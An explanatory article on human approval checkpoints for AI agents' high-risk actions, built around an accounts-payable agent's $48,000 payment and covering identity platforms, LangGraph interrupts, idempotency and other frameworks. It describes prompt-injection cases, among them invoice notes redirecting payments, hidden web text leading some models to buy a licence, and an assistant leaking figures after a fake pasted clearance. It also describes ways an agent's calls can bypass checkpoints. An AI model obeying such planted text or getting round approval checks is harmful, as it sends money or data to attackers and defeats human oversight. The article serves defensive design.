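# Human approval of AI agents' high-risk actions, and whether identity platforms will enforce it

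## What is an approval checkpoint, and what does it have to do with an agent's identity?

An approval checkpoint is a step where software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal by acting in other systems, such as by searching files, sending email, changing records or moving money. Most of these actions are harmless, and people don't want to be asked about them. An organisation may want a person to approve high-risk actions, which are those that are costly, hard to reverse, or expose money, data or systems to serious harm.

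The checkpoint usually sits in the software that runs the agent. But an agent also needs credentials before it can act, and in large organisations those usually come from an identity platform such as Microsoft Entra, which registers people and programs and controls which systems each can access. The platform can pause a person's sign-in to require more proof, but when a program requests access on its own behalf, it has mostly been able only to allow or block the request. Microsoft did not begin to move towards a third option, making the request wait for a human, until late 2026.

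### A $48,000 payment

Suppose a company runs an agent for accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' bills. An invoice arrives by email. The agent reads it, matches it to a supplier and proposes to pay $48,000.

The language model inside the agent produces text, so it cannot move money itself. To request a payment, it writes a tool call, a structured request for software to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function might be called "send payment", with the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number as its arguments. The orchestration framework, the software that runs the agent's loop of model and tool calls and keeps its state, receives the tool call and runs the function.

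The function then has to reach the payment service, which rejects any request without a valid credential. So the agent's software asks the identity platform for an access token, a short-lived credential. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes the sequence for Entra. The platform checks the request against the organisation's policies and issues the token if the request meets them. The agent then presents the token to the service, which validates it and uses its contents to determine what the holder may do. The payment service sends the money only after these steps. Each token has exactly one subject, the person or program the platform issued it to, and one audience, the service that will accept it.

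Real products are more cautious than the example. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software that reads PDF invoices from a mailbox and drafts purchase invoices, but never posts them on its own. The FAQ names two high-risk actions that need human approval every time: creating a vendor and turning a draft into a purchase invoice. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, a new vendor record stays blocked until somebody unblocks it, because finance staff usually call the vendor back to confirm its bank account. The overview is less strict about drafts, where a supervisor's review can depend on the agent's settings and on its confidence in its own suggestions. It also says Microsoft intends to make some steps optional in time.

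### Why hold the payment at all

One reason is that the agent may be wrong. It may pay the same bill twice, misplace a decimal point, or confuse two suppliers with similar names. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list unauthorised financial transactions and calls to real tools with incorrect parameters among the known failures of agents. They argue that testing beforehand cannot rule these out, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions and so cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs, though they doubt that people do this well under present designs. Somebody may also have to judge a payment before the agent makes it. Mercury, which provides business bank accounts, warns in its documentation page *Request to send money* that a sender generally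 cannot cancel or reverse a real-time payment.

The other reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The invoice might carry a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. A model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the invoice as text, and has no structural way to keep them apart, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains. Attackers are already trying this. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's own research, documents a fake software site whose hidden text directed agents to buy a $3 licence key. When the researchers exposed 26 models to it in a sandbox, with no spending limit, four made the payment. In a test reported in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a planted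 invoice note led a banking assistant to select the wrong payee, but the assistant asked the user to confirm and no money moved. It is hard to establish how often such attacks succeed. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, and that newer models were not consistently more robust. But success rates can depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the rate for one set of runs fell from 21.7% to 1.2% once the scorer checked the arguments of each tool call as well as the choice of tool. Even the lower rate is worrying, because a fraudster can send invoices at almost no cost.

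### Where a person could come in

A company could require human approval before the tool runs, before the identity platform issues the token, or at the payment service. The choice affects what the approver can learn and which actions can bypass approval.

Before the tool runs, the orchestration framework has the full proposal, including the supplier, amount, invoice and any reasons the model gave. It can save the agent's state, show the proposal to a person and continue after they answer. Security researchers have also converged on enforcing rules at this point, because a rule outside the model still holds when injected text has misled the model. The weakness is that the checkpoint covers only calls that pass through the framework. If a developer leaves a payment function off the list of those that need approval, or a second program holds the same credential, the $48,000 can go out without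 anyone reviewing it.

A checkpoint at the identity platform would cover every agent that needs the platform's tokens, regardless of who wrote the agent or which framework runs it. But an ordinary token request identifies a subject and an audience, not the supplier being paid or the amount. The platform also may not check each payment separately. Entra evaluates its policies whenever software requests a token, typically when the old one expires, so an agent could make several payments with one token. And if a service accepts some other credential, such as an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests), an agent with that credential can bypass the platform entirely.

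Consumer payments already use a similar arrangement. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet to which an agent submits a spend request. The wallet releases a credential only after the owner approves the request on the web or in a phone app, and Stripe can limit that credential to a particular amount, currency and merchant. When the service was announced in April 2026, owners had to review every request, although Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could proceed alone. A wallet credential differs from an identity platform's access token, but the design shows that a system can wait for a person's approval before issuing a credential, and can restrict the credential to roughly the purchase that person approved.

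A checkpoint at the service itself applies to the action in its final form. Stripe's *API keys* describes an option for businesses to tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent. If the accounts-payable agent used such a key to start an outbound payment, a default rule would interrupt the payment. As Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains, the agent's software receives an "approval required" error, Stripe files a request, and a designated reviewer approves or denies it in the dashboard or on a phone. Stripe then completes an approved payment itself and discards a denied one. A request that nobody approves expires after 14 days. An administrator can change or delete the default rules.

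Mercury gives its customers two ways to send money through its API. One queues the payment until an authorised user approves it, and that user cannot be the person who created the API token. The other, according to Mercury's *Send Money*, sends the payment immediately without running the organisation's approval rules. As a safeguard, Mercury accepts these requests only from listed internet addresses. Whether a human reviews the $48,000 depends on which route the agent's software calls. An administrator can settle that in advance by giving the agent a token that works only on the route with approval, so that the agent's credential stops it from bypassing the checkpoint at Mercury.

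### Whose identity the agent uses

Credentials belong to identities, and software can have an identity just as a person can. Microsoft defines a workload identity as one that an organisation assigns to software, such as an application, service or script, so that the software can prove what it is to other systems. For example, a script that uploaded the company's payments file every night would have a workload identity. An agent identity is a workload identity made specifically for an AI agent.

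Agents have a separate kind of identity partly because identities for ordinary applications assume stable software with a known owner, whereas an agent may exist for minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft also wants records to distinguish what an agent did from what an employee or an ordinary program did, which matters to an auditor asking how $48,000 left the account. According to Microsoft, each agent identity in Entra must have a sponsor, a person or group who answers for the agent's continued existence and can authorise its suspension. Sponsoring a payment agent does not amount to approving its payments.

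An agent sometimes acts under a user's identity instead of its own. Suppose a clerk in accounts payable signs in to the agent's application and asks it to pay the invoice. The agent can then use delegated access, which means that the clerk is the subject of its token and the agent can do only what the clerk could do. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how such a token can also carry the agent's identity as a separate entry, so that the payment service can tell that an agent was acting for the clerk.

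Now say the invoice arrives at two in the morning and the agent starts work by itself. This is application access, in which the agent acts under its own identity with no user present. The token's subject is the agent identity, and its permissions are those an administrator has granted to the agent. The model, the invoice and the sum may be the same as in the clerk's case. In practice, an agent may also request a token under its own identity while talking with a clerk, if it needs a service that the clerk has no right to use.

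The difference matters when an identity platform issues a challenge, which is a demand for further proof before it gives access. In multifactor authentication, the clerk types a password and then responds to a prompt on their phone to complete the sign-in. This works because someone who has stolen the password probably does not have the phone. It carries over fairly easily to agents under delegated access. In Microsoft's example, a policy can require a user to complete multifactor authentication before an agent reads their email.

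When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer a verification call, and the agent has only the credentials its operators stored for it. The platform could require a second secret, but the operators would have to store that too, probably within reach of whoever stole the first. Microsoft's *Implement security for workload identities* states that workload identities cannot perform multifactor authentication, which is why Microsoft's guidance for application access, as of mid-2026, offered blocking as the only control. *AI Identity* points out that OAuth 2.0, the common standard by which a program obtains limited access to another system, also assumes a person is there to consent.

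The company could still message its finance manager for approval. A login challenge requires the party requesting access to prove who it is, while an approval request is for somebody else to decide. Even the clerk's successful login at nine o'clock shows only that the clerk signed in, not that the clerk wants to pay this supplier $48,000.

### Permission, judgement and the approver

People often merge three questions when they discuss agents and approval: whether the agent may attempt the action, whether this instance of it should go ahead, and who approved it.

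The first concerns standing permission. An administrator might decide in January that the agent may pay registered suppliers up to $50,000, and the invoice in the example falls within that limit. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish this permission from approval, which they define as explicit confirmation by a user or designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. They separate both from authentication, which establishes who is acting. An identity alone does not provide even standing permission. The usual identity standards let a service identify the agent calling it, but *Before the Tool Call* (2026) observes that they do not settle what that agent may do on each call.

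Deciding whether this payment should go ahead requires judgement about the case. Even if the agent is well within its limit, the invoice may be a forgery or a duplicate of one the company paid last week. The answer can also change. If the finance manager approves on Monday and the supplier's bank details change on Tuesday, a payment that runs on Wednesday is no longer quite the one the manager approved. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty of controlling agents, since a delayed operation can run after its approval has stopped being valid.

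Even a sensible approval needs evidence of who gave it. Zhou and colleagues describe a recorded attack in which a group member asked a workplace assistant for figures from a confidential memo. The assistant refused at first. The member then pasted in a statement giving clearance, supposedly from the project lead, and the assistant disclosed the figures without checking with the lead. An "approved" entry in the payment agent's log would be no better evidence than that pasted statement if anyone in the chat could have caused it.

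An identity platform is well placed to help with two of the three questions, because it already holds standing permissions and can verify who is answering. It usually lacks the details needed for the judgement in between, because the supplier, the sum and the invoice are in the tool call and aren't sent to the platform with the token request.

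## How does an agent stop before an action and resume after a decision?

Because the payment's details are in the tool call, developers usually put the approval checkpoint in the orchestration framework. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026) writes that turning on a checkpoint takes one line of code in most agent frameworks, and argues that the hard parts are choosing which actions to hold, what the reviewer sees, and what happens between approval and execution.

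The last of these is hard because a person may answer in ten seconds or after a long weekend, and a program can't safely wait in memory that long. In Microsoft's example, an incident starts at 2 a.m. The on-call engineer sees the alert on a phone but wants to read the proposed fix at a desk in the morning, and by then the cloud host may have shut down the idle process. So the framework has to save the agent's state, stop, and later rebuild the agent from the saved copy. If the rebuilding goes wrong, a payment can go out twice, or after somebody has refused it.

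### The pause in LangChain and LangGraph

The company LangChain maintains two open-source libraries that illustrate how an agent stops and resumes. The LangChain library assembles an agent from a model and a set of tools. It is built on LangGraph, which runs the agent as a graph of steps, called nodes, and keeps the agent's state between steps. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the approval middleware, which is code that runs after the model responds and before the tools run.

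The model first produces a response, which may contain several tool calls. The middleware checks each call against the developer's policy, which is a list of tool names. A call to a tool marked `True` always pauses, while a call to one marked `False` or missing from the list runs without a pause. The developer can also attach a function named `when`, which examines a call's arguments and can hold a $48,000 payment while letting a $40 one through. Such functions are easy to get slightly wrong. One of LangChain's samples holds any database query that does not begin with `SELECT`. If the database tool accepts two statements at once, a query that begins with a harmless `SELECT` and continues with a deletion would not be held.

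When a call needs review, the middleware raises an interrupt. According to LangChain's guide to interrupts, LangGraph does this with an exception, which programs normally use to report errors. The exception abandons the current step and travels up through the code until LangGraph's runtime catches it. Programmers often wrap unreliable code in a handler that catches every error and carries on, but such a handler also catches the interrupt, so the agent never pauses.

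The runtime then saves the agent's state through a component called a checkpointer. LangChain's *Checkpointers* describes the saved state as snapshots grouped into threads. Each thread has an ID, such as "invoice-1182", and the software must supply the same ID to resume the run, because a new ID starts an empty thread. The simplest checkpointer keeps snapshots in the program's memory, and LangChain warns that a restart erases them. A company that expects to wait for a finance manager's decision needs a checkpointer that writes to a database.

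With the state saved, the company's application receives the name and arguments of the pending call and can show them to the manager. No process has to stay running in the meantime, and LangGraph sets no limit on the wait. The manager can answer in four ways:

- **Approve** runs the call with the arguments the model proposed.
- **Edit** runs it with arguments the manager has changed.
- **Reject** skips the call and returns an error to the model, with the manager's reason if there is one.
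- **Respond** skips the call and gives the manager's text to the model as a successful result.

The last option is for tools whose only purpose is to ask a person a question. LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals. If a manager responded "don't pay this" to a payment request, the model would receive a success message from the payment tool, and the agent might then mark the invoice as paid. Developers can choose which of the four answers each tool allows.

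After a reviewer edits a call, the model's own message still records the original. The middleware adds a note explaining that a human replaced the call and what ran instead, with an instruction not to issue the original again. LangChain still advises reviewers to make only small changes, since a large one may lead the model to reconsider its plan and run the tool several times. A rejection also reaches the model only as text, so the default instruction not to retry can't prevent another attempt. The policy protects against this because it would hold a second payment call just as it held the first.

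### The payment agent in code

A shortened version of the accounts-payable agent looks like this in Python:

```python
def large_payment(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount_cents"] > 100_000   # $1,000

agent = create_agent(
    model=MODEL,
    tools=[read_invoice, send_payment],
    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
        interrupt_on={
            "send_payment": {
                "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
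                "when": large_payment,
            },
        },
        interrupt_mode="per_call",
    )],
    checkpointer=database_checkpointer,
)

config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "invoice-1182"}}

# First run: returns when the agent reaches the payment
result = agent.invoke(task, config=config, version="v2")
pending = result.interrupts[0]
notify_finance_manager(pending.id, pending.value["args"])

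# Later, perhaps on another machine, with the stored interrupt ID
decision = {"type": "approve"}          # or "reject", with a message
agent.invoke(Command(resume={pending_id: decision}),
             config=config, version="v2")
```

The first `invoke` ends with the payment unsent. The second loads the saved state, matches the decision to the pending call and runs or skips the tool. The $1,000 threshold is arbitrary. The code leaves out "edit" because a manager who could edit the call could both write the bank details and approve them, and finance departments usually divide those jobs between two people. A manager who spots a wrong account number has to reject the payment and let the agent propose it again.

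The `notify_finance_manager` function needs careful design. Holloran advises showing the reviewer the tool's name and real arguments, with a description of the effect computed by ordinary code. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute, because planted text that corrupts the action can also make the explanation convincing. In Holloran's example, a reviewer would immediately notice the error in "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", while "I'm processing the customer's refund" hides it.

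### Side effects that happen twice

When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the whole node instead of continuing from the line where it stopped, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If a payment step adds an entry to the ledger, pauses for approval and then pays, the ledger gets one entry when the step pauses and another when it resumes. The repeats can multiply if the code prompts the user in a loop until it gets a valid answer. According to LangChain's guide, the first resume replays one round of the loop, the second replays two, and so on.

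If a node asks several questions, a saved answer can also be applied to the wrong one, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by position. Say the payment step asks first whether to accept a new supplier and then whether to pay. The manager says yes to the supplier. Before the step resumes, a colleague registers the supplier, so the code skips the first question. LangGraph then uses the saved "yes" to answer the payment question. LangChain tells developers never to skip or reorder interrupts within a node.

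Its main advice is to put code with external effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. A separate node helps because LangGraph records which nodes have finished. LangChain says that if several nodes run in parallel and one fails, resuming does not rerun the successful ones. Other frameworks handle the restart differently. In CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, an addressing system underlies the interrupt and resume process, and a developer's component must check, among other things, whether it was interrupted before. This is more work for the developer, who is then less likely to overlook that the component runs a second time.

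Even with careful ordering, a crash after approval can make an agent repeat an action. The bank may accept a payment, and the agent's process may crash before the framework records that the step finished. On restart, the saved state shows an approved payment that has not run, so the agent pays again. According to LangChain's *Durability*, LangGraph can save its state before the next step starts, while the next step runs, or only when the graph exits. Saving only on exit leaves the most time for this error, because a crash at any point between the payment and the exit loses the record of the payment. Saving before the next step starts shortens that time but doesn't eliminate it, because the bank's records and the company's database are separate systems and one has to change before the other.

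The usual remedy is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with setting an invoice's status to "paid". Sending $48,000 is not idempotent, so the agent's software attaches a unique string, the key, to the payment request, and the payment service stores it with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome without sending the money again. The retry must carry the same key as the first attempt, so the software has to build the key from saved information rather than generate a new random string each time.

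Holloran suggests using the tool call's ID as the key. This prevents a duplicate payment when someone double-clicks the approve button, when a call is retried after a timeout, or when a worker crashes after paying but before saving. It does not help if the model proposes the same payment again in a new call, because that call has a new ID. A key made from the supplier and the invoice number covers both cases, but the company then needs another way to handle invoices it pays in instalments.

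### Answers that miss their call

LangChain runs the `when` function again on resume. If it now returns `False`, the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer and the tool runs, even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a company might hold any payment that takes the day's total above $100,000. On Monday afternoon, the $48,000 payment pushes the total over the limit and the agent pauses. When the manager rejects it on Tuesday morning, the day's total is back at zero, so the function returns `False` and the payment goes out. The `large_payment` function above avoids this fault because it depends only on the amount in the saved call, which doesn't change.

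An approval can also be matched to the wrong action when the model proposes several at once, as it might with a mailbox full of invoices. In LangChain's default mode, one interrupt lists every call that needs review, and the application returns a list of decisions in the same order. If the application sorts the payments by size for the manager and doesn't restore the original order, the approval of a $480 payment may be applied to a $48,000 one.

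The newer per-call mode gives every held call its own interrupt, and the application attaches each decision to an ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. It gives JavaScript developers the same advice. But if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers can run while their interrupts still show as pending. Answering those interrupts again runs the tools twice. LangChain advises checking the answers beforehand or sending them one at a time. An idempotency key would provide a second defence.

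Deciding on actions separately can also hide how they depend on each other. In LangChain's example, a user asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them. In one turn, the model proposes both writing the archive file and deleting the rows, and the two interrupts arrive in no fixed order. The sample reviewer approves writing the file and rejects the deletion, with the message that the rows should be archived first. A reviewer who saw only the deletion could not have known that the archive didn't exist yet.

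### Requests that go stale

A saved request preserves the model's proposal, but the supplier's bank details may change while the agent waits, or a clerk may pay the invoice by hand. LangChain advises developers in its guide to reread external facts such as prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before making any change. Roles may also change while the request waits, so Holloran recommends checking at execution that the approver is allowed to carry out the action personally. Without this check, a support agent who isn't allowed to issue a $5,000 refund could still cause one by approving it.

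These checks belong inside the payment tool, immediately before the money moves. In pseudocode:

```text
send_payment(call_id, supplier, account, amount, invoice):
    approval = load_approval(call_id)
    refuse unless approval.status is "approved" and has not expired
    refuse unless the arguments equal those the approver saw
    refuse unless the approver may still approve this amount
    refuse unless account is still the one on file for supplier
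    refuse unless invoice is still unpaid
    payment_service.pay(account, amount,
                        idempotency_key = supplier + invoice)
```

The check on the arguments stops the model, or a bug, from changing the payment between the decision and the execution. When the account on file has changed, the function refuses and does not simply substitute the new one. The manager approved a payment to the old account, and a change of bank details during the wait might be exactly the fraud the checkpoint was meant to catch. The agent should make a fresh request showing the new account. (A real tool would also record the refusal and tell the model the reason, so that it could correct the request or explain the problem.)

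When a company already has a separate system for approvals, such as the payment service itself, LangChain advises treating the message that resumes the agent only as a sign that somebody has come back. The agent submits the job to the outside system once, saves the job's number, and looks up its status there when it resumes. If the job is still pending, the agent pauses again without submitting another. If the request changes, the agent submits a new job and leaves the original alone. Developers are then not tempted to let any program that can resume the agent decide whether the payment goes through.

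### Requests that nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely, so someone clearing out an old inbox can answer a forgotten request months later. The application therefore needs its own deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. For high-risk actions, the usual rule is to refuse the action. El Bruno (2026) summarises this as "Silence is not consent" in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*

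El Bruno wrote a sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework after an online audience member asked whether approvals could expire. The program gives the user five seconds to answer and makes at most five attempts. It tries again if the answer is missing or unintelligible, and treats a cancellation, an input failure or running out of attempts as a denial. A denial stays in force for the rest of the user's request, and the program limits how many rounds of approval the model can start, so the agent can't keep asking until the user gives in.

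A five-second deadline suits a demonstration at a keyboard, but a payment that needs approval from two departments could reasonably wait for days. The deadline should probably depend on how quickly the facts behind the request go out of date. A long deadline needs a clock outside the paused run, because the run isn't executing and can't time itself out. A scheduled job can mark old requests as expired. The database must allow each request to leave the "pending" state only once. Otherwise, if a manager clicks "approve" just as a request expires, one part of the system could record the payment as approved and another as refused.

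Refusal by default can block actions that should go ahead. If the finance manager is on holiday, suppliers get paid late. If an agent requests approval to shut down a failing machine, doing nothing can be more dangerous than shutting it down. A company can reduce the problem by sending an unanswered request to a second approver before it expires.

### How other frameworks hold the call

The pause works much the same way in other products, but they differ in who stores the unfinished work and how much the reviewer can change.

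Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit, ends the run instead of suspending it. A developer marks a function as always requiring approval. According to Microsoft's tutorial *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, when the model calls that function, the agent returns a request containing the function's name and arguments instead of a final answer. The application collects a yes or no and passes it to the agent in a new run. *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* gives cancelling a customer's order, charging a card and deleting a record as examples of actions that need approval. The tutorial shows no way to edit the arguments. It includes a version without a stored session, in which the application sends back the original question, the approval request and the answer together. An application built that way should keep its own copy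 of the request, so that nobody can alter a payment request on its way back.

Microsoft has recently worked on saving agents' work across restarts. In September, *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the Python connection between agents and user interfaces had gained saved workflows, resumption and better continuity for approvals. On 1 December, *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) described the general release of a Durable Extension for the framework. One of its design decisions concerns upgrading from version 1 to version 2 without downtime. This matters for approvals because the software may be updated during a pause of several days. LangGraph, for instance, matches saved answers to questions by position, so an update that adds a question to a paused step would shift those positions.

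Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service runs agents on the company's cloud. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists long-running resilience for hosted agents as generally available. A developer can also keep the whole decision outside the service. The workshop *M13 · Human-in-the-Loop & REST* shows how Foundry's Responses API returns a tool call without running it, so the developer's code can send it to a person first.

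A hosted agent can pause indefinitely without keeping a connection open because the service stores the chain of turns, according to Microsoft documentation cited in *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026). Bertram warns, however, that retention limits end the wait. The guide is useful mainly for distinguishing real checkpoints from setups that don't stop the agent. A team may say that its agent requires human approval when it only posts an approval card in a chat channel, with no workflow waiting for the answer, or relies on a true-or-false field that the calling program fills in itself. Bertram also points out that Foundry has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals, so the customer's application has to establish who answered.

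The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, works more like LangGraph. Holloran describes a `needsApproval` option that can be a fixed setting or a function of the call. The run returns a list of interruptions and a state object. The application approves or rejects each interruption, then passes the state object back to continue the run. For a wait of several hours, the application has to save the state in a storable form. The SDK records the decision, but the developer has to build an audit trail of who made it and when.

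Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted service, has two settings that developers sometimes confuse. With user confirmation, Bedrock sends the proposed function and its parameters to the application and waits for a confirmation or denial. With return of control, Bedrock gives the call to the application, which runs the function instead of Bedrock and sends back the result. Return of control becomes an approval checkpoint only if the developer adds a person, and the developer can let that person change anything. Amazon's open-source toolkit, Strands Agents, uses interrupts. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a handler that runs tools the developer has allowed or trusted and pauses for the rest. The handler needs a separate session manager to keep the state between requests.

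With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a call can pause after it has left the agent's framework. The agent's software connects as a client to a program called an MCP server, which provides the tools. Through a feature called elicitation, the server can ask the user to fill in a form in the middle of a tool call. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after the protocol, servers commonly kept the paused call in memory with a connection open, and the answer had to reach the same server process. That worked on a laptop, but in a large deployment a routine update could destroy the process while the user was still reading the form. In a newer design, the server ends its response and gives the client a value describing where to continue. The client later retries with the user's answer, and any copy of the server can finish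 the job. A server that relies on this value should sign it or otherwise protect it, since a client could alter the payment it describes.

| System | Where the call waits | What survives a restart | What the reviewer may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | In middleware, before the tool runs | The agent's state, if the checkpointer uses a database | The arguments, and in batched mode the tool as well |
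| Microsoft Agent Framework | In the framework, which ends the run with a request | The session or messages that the application has stored | Nothing in the documented approval, which is yes or no |
| Foundry hosted agents | In Microsoft's hosted service | The chain of turns, within retention limits | Nothing in the documented approval, which is yes or no |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | In the SDK, before the tool runs | The run's state, if the application has saved it | Nothing, but a rejection can carry a reason |
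| Bedrock user confirmation | In Amazon's service, before the function runs | The session, until it times out | Nothing, since the answer is confirm or deny |
| Bedrock return of control | In the application, which runs the function | The session, and whatever the application has saved | Whatever the application allows |
| Strands Agents | In the toolkit, before the tool runs | The session, if the developer adds a session manager | Nothing in the basic approval |
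| MCP elicitation | In the tool's server, during the call | Nothing in the older in-memory design, a continuation value in the newer one | The fields in the server's form |

For the payment agent, the second column after the product's name probably matters most. A finance manager only needs to answer yes or no, but if a restart erases the request, the manager will be approving something that no longer exists.

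### Calls that take another route

These checkpoints cover only the calls that reach them, and the agent's credential may still work for a call made by another route. The payment service cannot detect whether a framework paused a request that arrives with a valid access token, unless the company has built that check into the service.

An agent can bypass the checkpoint without intending to. Many agents have a tool for running code or shell commands. If the payment credential is stored where that code can read it, a few lines of Python can send the $48,000 directly, and the framework will register only a call to the code tool. A developer might also call the payment function from an ordinary LangGraph node that the middleware doesn't cover. MCP elicitation covers somewhat more, because the pause is built into the tool and applies to every client of that server, but it doesn't stop a program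 that contacts the bank's interface directly.

Developers can close some of these routes by moving the bank credential to a small payment service, where code written by the model cannot steal it. The agent would submit proposals to this service, which alone would hold the credential and would run the checks in the pseudocode above. This follows LangChain's advice that, if a loss of permission must take effect immediately, developers should enforce it at the point where the effect happens. But each team has to build such a service for its own agents, and an administrator responsible for hundreds of agents cannot readily tell which teams have done so.

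A refusal in the framework also does not reach the identity platform. If the finance manager rejects the payment, the agent's token for the payment service still works until it expires.

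## Which actions should wait for a human?

The payment agent's code holds any payment above $1,000 for human approval. Somebody at the company had to choose that threshold, because software can't apply a general definition of a high-risk action to a tool call. It needs a rule that gives a yes or no from the information available at that moment.

Suppose the agent has tools to read invoices, send email, create a supplier, update a supplier's record and send a payment. Developers can choose which calls to hold for approval based on the tool's name, its arguments, whether the company could undo the action, or a model's estimate of the risk. Each method gets some cases wrong.

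### A list of tools

The simplest rule is a list of tool names, like the policy in LangChain's middleware. If `send_payment` is on the list, every payment waits for approval. An auditor can read the list in a minute, and text planted in an invoice can't change it.

But the list doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same tool. It holds a $12 phone bill for approval along with the $48,000 invoice, and it misses harm done through tools that seem safe. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a security vendor's summary, gives the example of an attacker who tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. A list containing only the payment tool would let that email go. If the company adds the email tool, someone has to approve every email the agent sends, including routine confirmations that an invoice arrived.

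A list also works badly when one tool can do many things. If an agent has a tool for running any shell command, the company must either hold every command for approval, including harmless ones, or risk letting a destructive one through. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises developers to replace such open-ended tools with narrow ones. For example, an agent that only needs to write a file should have a tool that only writes files.

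### Rules on arguments

A finer rule depends on the call's arguments, such as the amount, the recipient and the environment (the live system or a test copy). The company might require approval for payments above $1,000 and for payments to any account added in the past month, but let the agent pay freely in a test system. These rules are still ordinary code, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception.

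An attacker can stay below these thresholds, however. Forty forged invoices for $950 each would take $38,000 without being held for approval, provided the fake supplier's account was more than a month old. A limit on the day's total would catch this, but whether a payment exceeds that limit can change while the request waits. The same rules also hold payments that hardly need a decision. The manager will approve the company's $48,000 rent every month, probably with less attention each time.

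### Reversibility and reach

Another approach is to ask whether the company could undo the action and how many people, records or systems it would affect. OpenAI took this approach with Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI ranked tasks and actions by the harm they could do to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result.

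OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk, ordered the wrong food, and put the wrong date on a medication reminder. The reminder takes seconds to correct, but only if the user notices before missing a dose, so whether an action is reversible can depend on who sees it and when.

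For the payment agent, this method rightly holds `send_payment`, but it wrongly treats a change to a supplier's bank details as low-risk, because the change affects one field in one record and a clerk can reverse it. If the new account number came from a forged email, the next routine payment goes to the thief, and that payment passes any check that the account matches the one on file. The company has to judge the update by the payments it makes possible. A block on the changed record, like the one Microsoft's payables agent puts on new vendors, would give somebody time to check the new details.

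### A model's risk score

A company can also have a model read each proposed call, with the invoice and the supplier's history, and return a risk score from 0 to 100. Software then holds any call that scores above a threshold. The model can respond to details that no rule covers, such as a printer paper supplier that suddenly bills for consulting.

The scoring model reads the same invoice as the agent, so a forgery that misleads one may also mislead the other, and the forger can include text aimed at both. For example, a line stating that the finance manager confirmed the new account by phone on Tuesday could make a fraudulent payment look safer than an honest one with no explanation.

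The agent's own model can also decide when to request human input. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes agents that do this when they are uncertain or need to clarify the user's intent. An orchestrator then decides whether to pass the request to a person. This helps prevent mistakes that have little to do with how dangerous an action is. If two suppliers have nearly the same name, asking at the start which one the user meant can prevent an hour of work on the wrong account. It helps much less against fraud, because an agent that has accepted a forged invoice as genuine has no uncertainty that would lead it to ask.

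In OpenAI's tests on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, its Operator agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 91% for Operator's successor, though OpenAI considered that an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The newer agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction. But OpenAI ran these tests to assess the models' own mistakes, and a high score doesn't establish that a model would still ask after an attacker had told it not to. The tests also measure only whether the model asked, not whether the user would then spot the error.

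OWASP advises developers to enforce authorisation in the systems that carry out the action instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed. A company can still use a model's score to add holds, as long as the score can't remove the holds that fixed rules require. If a forged invoice fools the scoring model, the company loses the extra protection, but a fixed rule can still hold every payment above $1,000.

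### What outside guidance asks for

OWASP recommends that a human approve an agent's high-impact actions, but does not list those actions or set a threshold amount. It treats missing approval as part of "excessive agency", in which an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its work requires. In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises a user's email can also send messages, and a malicious email causes it to forward private information. The developer can remove the sending function, give the assistant read-only access, or make the user press "send" on every message. The first two remedies don't require the user to review each message. Likewise, if the payment agent never needs to create suppliers, removing that tool is better than asking a manager to approve its use.

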